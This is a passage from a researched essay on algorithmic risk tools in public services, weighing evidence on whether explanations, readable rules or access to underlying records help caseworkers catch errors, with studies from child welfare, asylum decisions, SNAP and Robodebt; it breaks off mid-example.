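*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examined how well caseworkers' risk ratings match their written notes. The study used 2,000 cases from Washington State, where caseworkers rated families on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model and also wrote notes about them. An earlier research team had coded the notes into risk factors. Saxena and colleagues looked for cases in which the notes described a clear risk but the form recorded none, and cases in which the notes ruled out a risk that the form rated moderate or higher.

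| Risk factor | Risk in the notes, none on the form | No risk in the notes, risk on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Negative emotional condition of the child | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognise the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The middle column shows percentages of the cases whose notes described the risk, and the last column shows percentages of the cases whose notes ruled it out.

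The same caseworker wrote both the form and the notes, and either could be wrong, so these figures are not error rates for the form. Both could also be right. A worker might record serious sexual abuse on the form and then write in her notes that the child is no longer in danger, because the mother has taken steps to protect her. The notes and forms may also date from different days, and the researchers who coded the notes could have misread some of them.

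A supervisor who compared the notes with the form would see when only the notes described an unsafe home, and could ask the caseworker about it before anyone used the rating. In nearly a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form still didn't record one when researchers collected the files. Perhaps nobody had compared the two, or somebody had and saw no reason to change the form.

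Some questions on the Washington form could hardly be checked. One of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating was the parent's "cooperation with agency", and each step towards less cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5. Ratings of cooperation were also closely correlated with ratings of parenting skill and of how well a parent protected the child. Parents who refuse help may be worse at protecting their children, or a caseworker who had a bad meeting with a mother may have marked her down on several questions at once. A second caseworker could add up the points correctly without discovering that they came from one meeting. Saxena and colleagues note that parents had no say in these ratings, and that a parent's cooperation depends partly on the caseworker's skill.

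### Choosing an answer to get a result

People who know how the points add up can also choose answers to reach the result they want. Suppose a caseworker scores a family at 4 points for neglect, one short of the high-risk level at which her agency offers services. She thinks the family needs them. She had answered "no" to a one-point question about whether the home is physically unsafe, although the stair rail was loose. If she changes that answer to "yes", the total becomes 5 and the family is offered services.

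This could be a proper correction. If the agency's instructions list loose stair rails as a hazard, her first answer was wrong, and the near miss prompted her to reread the question. Staff who recheck borderline cases will find real mistakes, and an agency should want them to. But if she rechecks only when she dislikes the total, she will find only the mistakes that moved it away from the result she wanted.

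A caseworker is evading the tool if she knows the home is safe but ticks "unsafe" to add the point. Most real cases are probably less clear, since "unsafe" is vague enough for an honest person to answer either way. One way to tell is to show the answer and the evidence for it to a colleague who can't see the total. If the colleague would accept the answer, it can stand, whatever the caseworker's motive. If she can defend it only by explaining its effect on the score, she has secretly overridden the tool.

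A hidden override may lead to the right decision but leave a false record. In the earlier hotline example, a violent former partner had moved back into the home, and the rule had no condition for that. A screener who couldn't depart from the rule might invent a second report to reach the threshold. The investigation could protect the boy, but his family's file would contain a report that nobody made. His parents couldn't dispute the real reason for the investigation, because nobody had written it down. The next screener to read the file would count the invented report and wrongly conclude that the rule had worked.

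Allegheny's administrators kept their formula from staff partly to stop them from adjusting answers to get the score they wanted. Secrecy makes it harder to hit an exact total, but a worker who fills in a form can usually guess that "unsafe home" raises the risk. Secrecy also stops honest staff from finding mistakes in the sum. A better remedy is to make open overrides easy, so that a caseworker can write "violent ex-partner has returned" and raise the level without changing the answers. Snow cites experiments in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its results even slightly.

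It is hard to know how often staff adjust their answers to get the rating they want. The mismatches in Washington would look the same if a caseworker had been careless or changed her mind. An agency could plot the totals from many cases and check for unusually many just on one side of a cut-off and unusually few just on the other. In Virginia, a cluster of scores just under the limit for the tick might mean that officers were helping defendants they felt sorry for, but the plot could not show which defendants they had helped.

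False answers on a risk form can also affect later tools. Saxena and colleagues report that developers have used data from older risk forms to build newer prediction tools. If caseworkers often ticked "unsafe home" to get services for families they were worried about for other reasons, a tool trained on those answers could treat the tick as a sign of danger and give a higher score to a family with a loose stair rail.

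## In experiments, do visible reasons help people catch errors?

An agency rarely knows which of its tool's results were wrong, so it can't count how many errors its staff caught. Experimenters can, because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong. They can also show the reasons behind the same advice to some people and not others. But many experiments on visible reasons don't count caught errors, and usually measure how much people trust the advice or how often they agree with it. These measures can't replace that count, since a caseworker who trusts a tool more may well catch fewer of its errors.

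### Asylum cases with the rules on show

The closest test of the argument for readable rules comes from Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* They wrote 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit, modelled on those that the Dutch immigration service handles, and had participants grant or refuse each one. Participants decided in one of three ways:

- unaided, with only the case description
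- with "business rules", hand-written rules that codify the law, where they saw a suggestion and could look up the rules and input data behind it
- with machine learning, where they saw a suggestion and an estimate of its certainty

Everyone received the relevant law beforehand. The researchers used only cases whose outcome nobody had contested, so each had a right answer.

Half of the suggestions were wrong, with equal numbers of errors from the rules and from machine learning. The researchers produced the errors by writing cases with exceptions that no rule covered, entering false data, applying rules where they didn't fit, and training the machine-learning model partly on skewed data.

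| Average number of correct decisions out of 30 | Unaided | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced participants | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

People with the rules scored slightly higher than people with machine learning. These totals fit the net-benefit formula given earlier. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would get 15 cases right, so the rest of the score is the number of errors caught minus the number of correct suggestions overturned. That comes to 10.80 for the rules and 9.65 for machine learning.

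Janssen and colleagues conclude that people spotted more mistakes with the rules. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the totals, because the researchers don't report wrong suggestions caught separately from correct suggestions accepted. The totals imply that people caught, on average, at least 10.80 of the 15 wrong suggestions with the rules and at least 9.65 with machine learning. The whole difference in totals could still come from people with the rules overriding fewer correct suggestions.

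It is also surprising that people with either tool did better than people without one, because the suggestions were right half the time, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Perhaps the suggestions made people reread the cases, or the certainty estimates alerted them to the doubtful ones. Either way, some of the rules' advantage over unaided work probably didn't come from people reading the rules.

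Experience mattered more than the display, since experienced participants working unaided did better than inexperienced ones with the rules. But "experienced" meant having applied for a Dutch permit, which is very different from having decided hundreds of applications. Most participants were master's students on courses that lead to government work, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough officials. Participants did better with the rules than with machine learning by about the same margin whether or not they were experienced, so there is no sign that people needed experience to benefit from the rules.

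The paper's text and tables give different numbers of participants; one table lists 180. The published test values are far too high, apparently because the researchers divided by the wrong variance. When the tests are recalculated from the paper's table, the differences among the three conditions still look real, but the gap between rules and machine learning is only about 2.2 standard errors, which just passes the usual threshold.

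A bigger problem is that the two tools differed in more than whether their reasons were visible. An exception that no rule covers may simply be easier to notice than an error caused by skewed training data. To isolate the effect of seeing the reasons, an experimenter has to keep the advice identical and change only the display.

### The same price, with and without its formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether people could see the model's weights, and whether the model used two of the facts or all eight.

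The two-input version is about as readable as a model can be:

price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

People who saw this formula were the best at working out what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input version. They would have done better to follow it, because its predictions were more accurate than theirs on average.

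To test whether people noticed large mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which makes the predicted price far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups adjusted the prediction by about the same amount.

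The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, and gave nearly the same results. In the third, people priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, which used only the two-input version, the gap came back. But some participants also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the weights made no significant difference, and the message improved estimates overall.

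Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the cause is information overload, with people too busy with the weights to notice the odd apartment. They also considered anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen or named. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before giving their own. Those who saw the formula guessed well, so they had a number in mind that was too high. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the gap remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

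"Overload" seems a strong word for the effect of two weights and a constant. It may also be that people put their effort into following the sum, and when it comes out right, they feel as if somebody has checked the result. The red message would help in either case. A hotline could use a similar message to mark reports that arrive within a day or two of each other, so that a screener adding up points doesn't miss when two reports describe the same bruise.

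The model's mistake came from its weight for bathrooms, which was on the screen throughout. The researchers had used that weight to design apartments that the model would misprice. So the visible formula helped people who were looking for where the model would fail, but not people pricing one apartment after another.

A newer experiment suggests why explanations might both help and harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people an online price-classification task with AI advice and showed some of them which inputs had driven the advice. They counted how often people whose first answer was correct switched to wrong advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer such switches. But seeing the AI as more transparent was also associated with more trust in its competence and a stronger sense that it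 was responsible for the result, and both were associated with more switches. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and perceived responsibility, so naturally trusting people could account for part of the pattern.

### Police officers and advice that matches a hunch

Laypeople have little expertise in pricing apartments. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers on choosing where to wait for fleeing suspects, a task they knew from training and mostly from practice. The officers read up to three scenarios, a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and completed 294 in all. In each, a mock AI system recommended one of two locations.

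Interviews with other officers had established which location most of them would choose. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, most would pick the location by the highway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. Some participants received only the recommendation, and others also got a sentence explaining it.

When the advice matched police intuition, officers' trust averaged about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, with or without an explanation. When the advice went against intuition, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Whether the advice matched intuition had a statistically significant effect on trust, but whether it was explained did not. Officers were also more likely to follow advice they trusted.

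These results concern trust and agreement. They can't show whether anyone caught an error, because the study treated neither location as the right one. Selten and colleagues see some hope that officers will correct faulty advice, but an officer who rejects whatever contradicts his hunch will also reject good advice. The explanations also gave officers little to check. An officer could agree that robbers often take the highway without learning whether these robbers had taken it.

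*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a similar result for predictive policing. Retired police officers and laypeople received explanations as text, visuals or both. The combined version raised the officers' trust but didn't improve their decisions, and no version produced appropriate trust.

In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe appropriate reliance as neither stubbornly rejecting AI recommendations nor complacently accepting them. Average trust can't measure this. If an explanation raised trust in correct advice by one point and lowered trust in incorrect advice by one point, it would have succeeded, but average trust across equal numbers of each would not change.

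### Job counsellors and a list of six inputs

A field experiment with real clients allowed researchers to compare decisions with what happened later. It ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at six job centres of a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors must rate each newly registered person's risk of being out of work for a year or more. A model with 95 inputs proposed a rating of low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep it or replace it. At three centres, 77 counsellors saw the rating and the risk score. At the other three, 79 counsellors also saw the six inputs that had contributed most.

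The list came from a method called SHAP, which shares out a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model gives an average client a 20% risk. Knowing only that she is over 56 raises the figure to 30%, knowing only that she receives income support raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 70%. SHAP averages what each fact adds when it comes first and when it comes last:

age = (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

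income support = (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points

Together they account for the full 50-point rise, and the list would rank income support above age. With 95 inputs, no counsellor could redo this calculation. An important fact can also rank low because the model contains other, closely related facts. And a counsellor may easily read "over 56" as the reason the client will struggle to find work, when the list only shows how the model reached its figure.

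In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) found that counsellors were more confident in their final ratings when the list contained facts they themselves treated as strong causes of unemployment. In a later analysis of the same experiment, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) found that decisions were worse when the list included a fact whose role contradicted counsellors' beliefs. For example, a counsellor who thinks that a degree protects people from unemployment might see "degree" listed as raising the risk. Wan and colleagues suggest that she would then focus on this disagreement and neglect the client's other circumstances.

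So the list made counsellors more confident when it matched their own judgement and led to worse decisions when it didn't. This is discouraging for explanations of this kind, though the evidence has limits. The researchers randomised six centres rather than 156 counsellors, so a difference between offices could be mistaken for an effect of the list, though Wan and colleagues consider that highly unlikely. Many of the clients were also looking for work during the pandemic, which neither the counsellors nor a model trained on earlier records could have predicted.

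### Sibyl, an explanation screen for hotline workers

Child-welfare screeners in Larimer County, Colorado, helped design Sibyl, an interface that explains a removal score (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The score was calculated from 461 facts and was much like those in Allegheny and Douglas counties. In early sessions, the screeners complained that they didn't know how the score was calculated, so Sibyl's main page listed each fact with a red bar if it raised the score and a blue bar if it lowered it. Other pages let users change facts to see a new score, or look at past families with the same score.

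Thirteen screeners then completed 73 analyses of cases that combined real, anonymised call reports with artificial family data. They rated the page of bars helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, and the page for changing facts helpful in only 16.4%, although one Allegheny screener had wished for exactly what that page offered. Screeners had said earlier that it might be more useful to supervisors reviewing decisions afterwards.

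The study measured self-reported usefulness and trust. It did not measure decision quality, because the families were artificial and had no real outcomes. Zytek and colleagues looked for signs that people used the explanations to correct errors in the model's reasoning and saw none. They suggest this was because screeners had too little time, analysed each case themselves anyway, and ignored the score when they disagreed with it. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it matched their own view.

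Some comments, however, show screeners checking the tool. One saw that two parents' missing dates of birth counted as a large protective factor, and couldn't imagine why that would make a child safer. A score alone would have hidden this suspicious weight. Another noticed discrepancies between the call report and the tool's information, presumably because the researchers had paired real reports with artificial data. The study had accidentally included false inputs, but nobody counted them, so we don't know what share the screeners caught.

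### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears once the studies are compared by what they measured and what participants had to work with.

| Study | Wrong advice | Could participants verify the answer? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues | 15 of 30 cases | Yes, from the law and the case | Correct decisions |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | Two unusual apartments out of 12 | No, but the odd layout was visible | Correction of large mistakes |
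| Selten and colleagues | None defined | No | Trust and agreement |
| Wan and colleagues | The model's own errors | No, the outcome took a year | Decision quality |
| Zytek and colleagues | None counted | No | Usefulness and trust |

Readable reasons helped only in the Dutch asylum study, where people could verify the answer. Participants had the law in front of them, so a visible rule could lead them to the step that had gone wrong. This result fits Fok and Weld's account of verification. Caseworkers can likewise check whether a report is a duplicate, but not whether a judge will remove the child within two years.

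People may also be able to improve on a tool when they know something it leaves out, whether or not its reasons are visible. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information. In three of their comments, Sibyl's screeners explained their low trust by pointing to a key fact that the model had ignored. But people can see an omitted fact and still not use it, as in the apartment experiments, where everyone could see the number of bedrooms and the two-input formula plainly left it out.

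The remaining difference is how often the advice was wrong. Suppose people catch a share c₁ of errors with one display and c₂ with another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each display needs roughly this many wrong results:

n = 7.84 × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)²

If people catch 50% of errors without visible reasons and 65% with them, a study needs about 166 errors per group to detect the difference reliably. If a tenth of Sibyl's 73 analyses had carried a wrong score, there would have been only about seven errors, far too few to show whether reasons helped. Experimenters can add more errors deliberately, as Janssen and colleagues did, but people who see wrong advice in half of their cases may become more suspicious than a screener would be at work.

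### A trial with four screens

None of these experiments compares all four displays that an agency could choose from. A trial that did so could use closed, anonymised hotline cases, so that no family would suffer from a wrong score. The tool should be a checklist of about eight items, short enough to add up by hand but long enough for an explanation to leave something out. Every group would get the same recommendation and the same total on each case, with different information next to it:

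| Group | Shown with the total |
|---|---|
| Bare score | Nothing |
| Explanation | The two items that added most points |
| Readable rule | Every item, its points and the threshold |
| Record view | The stored reports, with dates and sources |

All the screeners would read the caller's account and could open the full case file in a separate program, as they can at work. If only the record-view group could open the file, that group would catch more false inputs simply because the others couldn't check them. The software would log which records people opened and how long they took.

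Each screener should see only one display, because someone who had learned the rule would still know it when she later saw only the scores.

Before the trial, experienced reviewers with the whole file and no time limit would determine the right decision for each case, and the researchers would drop the cases on which the reviewers disagreed. This would let them count errors, but it would leave out the hardest cases. The researchers would then plant errors in six of 24 cases, each large enough to reverse the recommendation. In two, the software would count a duplicate report; in two, it would add up the points wrongly; and in two, the caller would mention something important that the checklist doesn't cover, such as a violent former partner who has just moved back in. Screeners would get no feedback during the session, so they couldn't learn how often the tool was wrong.

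The main results would be the shares of wrong and correct recommendations that each group overturned. Screeners would also write one line of reasons for each override, because someone who rejects a wrong score only because it "feels high" has corrected the error without finding its cause, such as a duplicate report. A questionnaire at the end could measure trust.

Half of each group could record a decision before seeing the tool's result. The third apartment experiment suggests this might help people notice unusual cases, and researchers could also see who had abandoned a correct first answer.

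Comparing results across the three types of error would separate the rival explanations. Only the readable-rule group could find a wrong sum directly. The record-view group might do just as well on duplicates, because it would see both reports. The two lines of argument predict opposite results for the violent partner. If advocates are right, screeners who can see that the checklist ignores adults in the home will account for him in their own assessment. But if screeners behave like the people who saw the apartment formula, they will follow the points and give him too little weight.

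The six wrong results each screener sees would not be independent observations, because careful screeners catch more errors of every type. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, each group would need 166 × (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 249 wrong results instead of 166, or about 42 screeners. Four groups would need 168 screeners. Getting a separate answer for each type of error would take about 368, more than twice as many, because each screener sees only two errors of each type. No single hotline has that many screeners, but the ten agencies with new federal grants for predictive tools might find enough between them, and they could run the trial before they choose a screen.

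## Does access to the underlying records help more than an explanation?

None of the experiments so far directly compares records with explanations, so the best evidence comes from agencies whose staff have had both a score and the records behind it.

Under the invented hotline rule, a family gets 2 points because "a parent has had an earlier case with the agency". The screener can see from the rule that this fact counted, and an explanation of an opaque score might list it too, but neither shows whether it should have counted. She opens the record and finds that the case dates from 2004, when the mother was nine and the agency was investigating her father. If the condition is meant for people investigated as parents, the 2 points are a mistake.

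A record view lets a caseworker see who supplied each stored fact, how old it is, whether another entry describes the same event, and what else was going on at the time. She may read an anonymous call made the day after a custody hearing differently from a hospital's report.

But if the tool shows only a score, she can't learn from the records how much weight it gave the 2004 case, or whether it used that record at all. An explanation identifies the facts that moved the score but gives no evidence that they are true. The two work well together, since she could use an explanation to decide which of forty records to open first.

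### A trial in which every team had the records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the strongest field evidence, from a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about six workers decided which reported families to investigate. One member usually searched the databases while another typed notes into a shared document.

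Like Allegheny's tool, this one gave each child a removal score from 1 to 20. It used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's earlier contact with child protection, but not the current allegation. Staff could look up nearly all of this information themselves. The screen showed the score for only a random selection of households, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

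Teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. But children in the score group had fewer hospital visits for injuries:

| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.210 | −0.060 | −0.107 to −0.013 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.660 | −0.10 | −0.21 to 0.01 |
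| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.168 | −0.020 | −0.063 to 0.023 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.020 | −0.007 | −0.016 to 0.002 |
| Recorded maltreatment | 0.013 | −0.001 | −0.010 to 0.007 |

The first row shows the paper's main result, a 29% fall in injuries, with an interval from about 6% to about 51%. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Grimon and Mills report. Of the five outcomes, only injuries have an interval that excludes zero. An index combining all five fell by 0.061 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.120 to −0.002. Visits for Covid-19 did not fall, which makes it less likely that injuries fell simply because parents avoided hospitals that might report them.

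These figures cover only the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they did not specify this subsample in advance. They chose it to have at least eight months of hospital records for every child, and because staff could see everyone's score once the trial ended. Those are sensible reasons, but researchers who choose a sample after writing their plan have more chances to find an effect. With all the children included, the index fell by 0.049, and the interval (−0.100 to 0.002) just includes zero.

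Teams that saw the score didn't investigate more of the high scorers. Grimon and Mills think the score prevented injuries by helping teams pick out the children in most danger, whatever their scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Teams also seem to have become better at deciding when a high score didn't call for a visit. Among children who scored 20 and whom the county didn't investigate, later harm was far above average when the team hadn't seen the score and close to average when it had, though this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

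The teams' notes give some idea of what changed. With the score, 63% of notes mentioned siblings or custody, up from 59% (the interval for the rise is −0.2 to 8.4 percentage points), and 69% included words about timing, up from 65% (0.2 to 8.4 points). Grimon and Mills take this to mean that teams paid more attention to the current allegation in the light of the family's history. The word counts are weak evidence for that. The timing list includes "prior" and "past" as well as "new", "current" and "immediate", so a team that discussed only old reports would also raise the figure. The researchers also chose these lists after two open-ended analyses of the notes had found no pattern.

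Nearly all of the fall in harm was among referrals whose notes showed uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". An unsure team has the most reason to go back to the file. These teams also saw the score before they deliberated, whereas the teams in the Douglas County transcripts had already reached a decision when they saw it.

The trial's most striking result is less certain. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were about 43 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when the team had no score, and only about 2 points more likely when it had one. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and the change isn't statistically significant in the analysis the researchers registered in advance.

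Every team could open the records, and the trial varied only whether they saw the score. It shows that a score without an explanation can help staff who can open the records, but not how much the records contributed. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to look at a family's history. Staff also knew more about the tool than Allegheny's screeners did, because they had helped design it and knew what information it used and left out. An agency that copied the display without the training might get a different result.

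A county could give some teams a single dated timeline for each family, leave the others to search separate databases, and compare the results. It could not responsibly measure the effect of having the records at all, because that would mean taking them away from half of its teams.

### Bristol keeps the records and drops the scores

Staff in Bristol, England, also had linked records and risk scores, but they seem to have made little use of the scores. A joint team from the city council and the police launched the Think Family Database in 2016. It combines data from social care, schools, housing, the police, the health service and the benefits system.

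According to Bristol City Council, the screen its social workers use shows a person's school, doctor and lead practitioner, counts of recent events in the family, and incidents recorded by the police. This is a view of the records with some of the detail left out. The screen also shows which service each concern came from, so the social worker can call that service for context.

The team also built models that scored children's risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Staff saw scores from 1 to 100 next to information from the case files, according to *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is at risk*, an opinion piece by Hurfurt, a researcher at the privacy group Big Brother Watch.

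Bristol and Somerset councils commissioned an evaluation from Social Finance, a non-profit organisation. By Bristol's account, it found that the database gave staff a comprehensive view of a family, saved them significant time and helped them offer support sooner. The evaluators also called the risk models the database's "weakest element", according to *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, a 2026 investigation by the local news organisation The Bristol Cable. Bristol's summary omits this criticism.

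Staff told the evaluators that the models missed girls they knew to be victims of criminal exploitation. Some victims of sexual exploitation scored lower than people involved in burglary. One staff member was uncomfortable using the scores because nobody could say where the numbers came from. Another used to work through a list of 30 names, emailing colleagues and checking the details, but largely gave up because it took so long. Gary Davies, who led the project, says practitioners weren't really using the scores because they didn't understand or value them.

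Bristol's council shut down both exploitation models in 2023 as "not fit for operational use", but the database is still running. Unlike staff in Colorado, Bristol's staff did not know what went into the scores. The models may also have been worse than Colorado's, in which case staff were right to ignore them.

Nobody knows how many people the models wrongly flagged. Hurfurt estimates that the sexual exploitation model wrongly flagged about 90 children. The council told him that the model flagged about 450 children and that about 80% of its flags were correct, so he took 20% of 450. His estimate doesn't identify which children were wrongly flagged, and it depends on how the council decided that a flag was correct. The Bristol Cable cites internal documents and testimony that raise concerns about wrongly identified victims and suspects, but gives no count.

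A count may no longer be possible, because Social Finance could not find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of why the models were shut down. Staff could not have worked out the scores from the family records, even with all of them on the screen, and the evaluators can't work them out now.

### Flags that point to a mismatch

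Some newer tools show where two records differ. Suppose an applicant for food benefits reports earning $1,200 a month, but a pay slip in her file shows $1,500. If the flag gives both figures, the caseworker knows what to check and can settle the question by reading the slip or asking the applicant. The caseworker can check the mismatch without knowing how the software found it, as with the path through Fok and Weld's maze.

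US states now have a strong financial reason to buy tools that find errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main federal food benefit. Under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026).

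Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with written rules to look for errors and inconsistencies before the state approves a case. Nevada bought a system from the software company SAS that scores the risk of benefit decisions each month, so staff can start with the decisions most likely to contain errors.

Nevada's staff get a score that is easier to check than a child-protection score because it predicts whether a case already contains a payment error. A worker who opens a high-scoring case can look for the wrong payment that day, while a hotline screener would have to wait two years to learn whether a judge removed the child. But a score alone doesn't show the worker where to look, so she has to review the whole case. If she finds nothing, she can't be sure whether the tool was wrong or she missed the error.

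The published results don't show how well either tool works. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes a state official who said that MiCARA had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. The article attributes his figure of more than $150,000 in potential errors to about 1,500 of those reviews, while Blake attributes it to all 17,500. That is about $100 per case by the article's account and about $9 by Blake's. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases. SAS (2026) reports that caseworkers in Nevada found $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months of results.

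The error rate counts underpayments and overpayments but not eligible people whom a state wrongly rejects, as News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) points out. A state could therefore lower its rate with a tool that never looks for wrongly rejected families. Even staff who checked every flag perfectly would miss them.

A mismatch also doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to review unemployment claims, treated any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud. It also created some discrepancies by averaging people's income. Suppose a man earns $520 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over the quarter, his income is $200 a week, so he appears to have hidden wages while claiming. A caseworker with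 his weekly pay slips could see at once that he had reported his income truthfully. News From The States reports that the state auditor later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraud and found that 93% involved no fraud.

The ACLU of Michigan warns in *AI SNAP Benefits FOIA* (2026) that AI tools can raise the risk of denial in complex cases and for applicants with limited English. Those may also be the cases where a worker needs to talk to the applicant, perhaps through an interpreter, to find out whether a mismatch is an error.

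### Can a caseworker check a summary?

Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, could help staff with files that are too long to read. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that caseworkers struggle to find the main issues in dense notes, and that homelessness caseworkers saw value in tools that summarise them.

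Their own study, with a large Canadian child welfare agency, tested a different use. Families there have a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers had a language model mark which case notes dealt with these goals, and they labelled the same notes by hand to measure its performance. They concluded that such tools could help workers notice when a case was progressing or going wrong. But the tools missed the developments practitioners most wanted help with, which only a trained social worker would recognise.

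A caseworker can check a label of this kind by opening the note. A summary is harder to check because it can omit something important as well as say something false. Suppose a model turns 200 notes into 12 statements, each linked to its source notes. The caseworker can check each statement by opening those notes. If one says that the school "repeatedly reported bruising", she might find that both linked reports describe the same bruise.

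The links don't lead to notes that the summary left out, such as one recording that a neighbour heard the father threaten the boy. To be sure that nothing is missing, she would have to read the other 188 notes. Sampling doesn't help much. If the summary missed one crucial note and she read 20 of the 188 at random, she would have only an 11% chance of finding it. So she can check a summary for false statements without rereading the file, but not for omissions. The same is true of the written briefings that Snow's practitioners received.

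Agencies can make omissions easier to spot. A timeline could show all 200 notes and highlight the 12 that the summary used, so that a caseworker would notice if the summary used nothing from the past three months. She could also search the file for the father's name, which doesn't depend on which notes the model selected. If she would otherwise have read only the last ten notes, a summary with one serious omission might still leave her better informed.

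### Time, privacy and gaps in the file

Teams in the Colorado trial spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision, with several people sharing the work. A screener working alone may need hours to read everything about a large family, and the example of the Bristol worker with the 30 names shows what can happen when checking takes too long. Records are therefore most useful when staff know which ones to open. An explanation or a discrepancy flag can help them choose, and in Colorado even a score alone may have prompted teams to look again.

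An agency can also save time by bringing the records together in one place, but this reduces people's privacy. The Bristol Cable understands that the Think Family Database contains records on about 475,000 current and former residents. The council relies on legal powers to share the data rather than on people's consent. A government advisory body criticised this practice in 2021 with the words "Legality is not the same as legitimacy". Hurfurt fears that people will be less open with doctors and schools if they know that others may see what they say. The council limits access by giving schools less detail than social workers and by removing access for staff who no longer need it. A short readable rule intrudes less on privacy, because a screener who only has to check three conditions needs to see far fewer records.

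Even complete, accurate records can mislead, because families who rely on public services leave more entries than families who pay for help privately. A caseworker could confirm every entry and still learn nothing about the problems a richer family handled privately.

In Colorado, teams could not see children's medical histories, yet the fall in harm associated with the score was largest among children who had recently been to hospital for reasons that can point to maltreatment. Teams might have made even better choices if they could have seen those visits. But then about six people would have read a child's medical history for each report. In roughly seven out of ten cases, the county would not have investigated, and the family might never have learned that anyone had reported them.

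## Which errors escape case-by-case checking?

A case file often contains evidence that a result is wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed welfare debts that people's pay slips could have disproved, and some of its own staff objected at the time. In other failed systems, staff could have confirmed every fact in every file without finding the fault.

### A rule that a pay slip could disprove

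Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The federal judge Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the Australian system, known as Robodebt, took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to explain the difference, and it claimed a debt if it didn't get a sufficient answer. Michigan's MiDAS system made the same mistake by averaging quarterly wages.

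Suppose a woman has no work from July to December and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. In January she finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and keeps the job until the end of June. To keep the sums short, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (These are invented rates.) The software would calculate:

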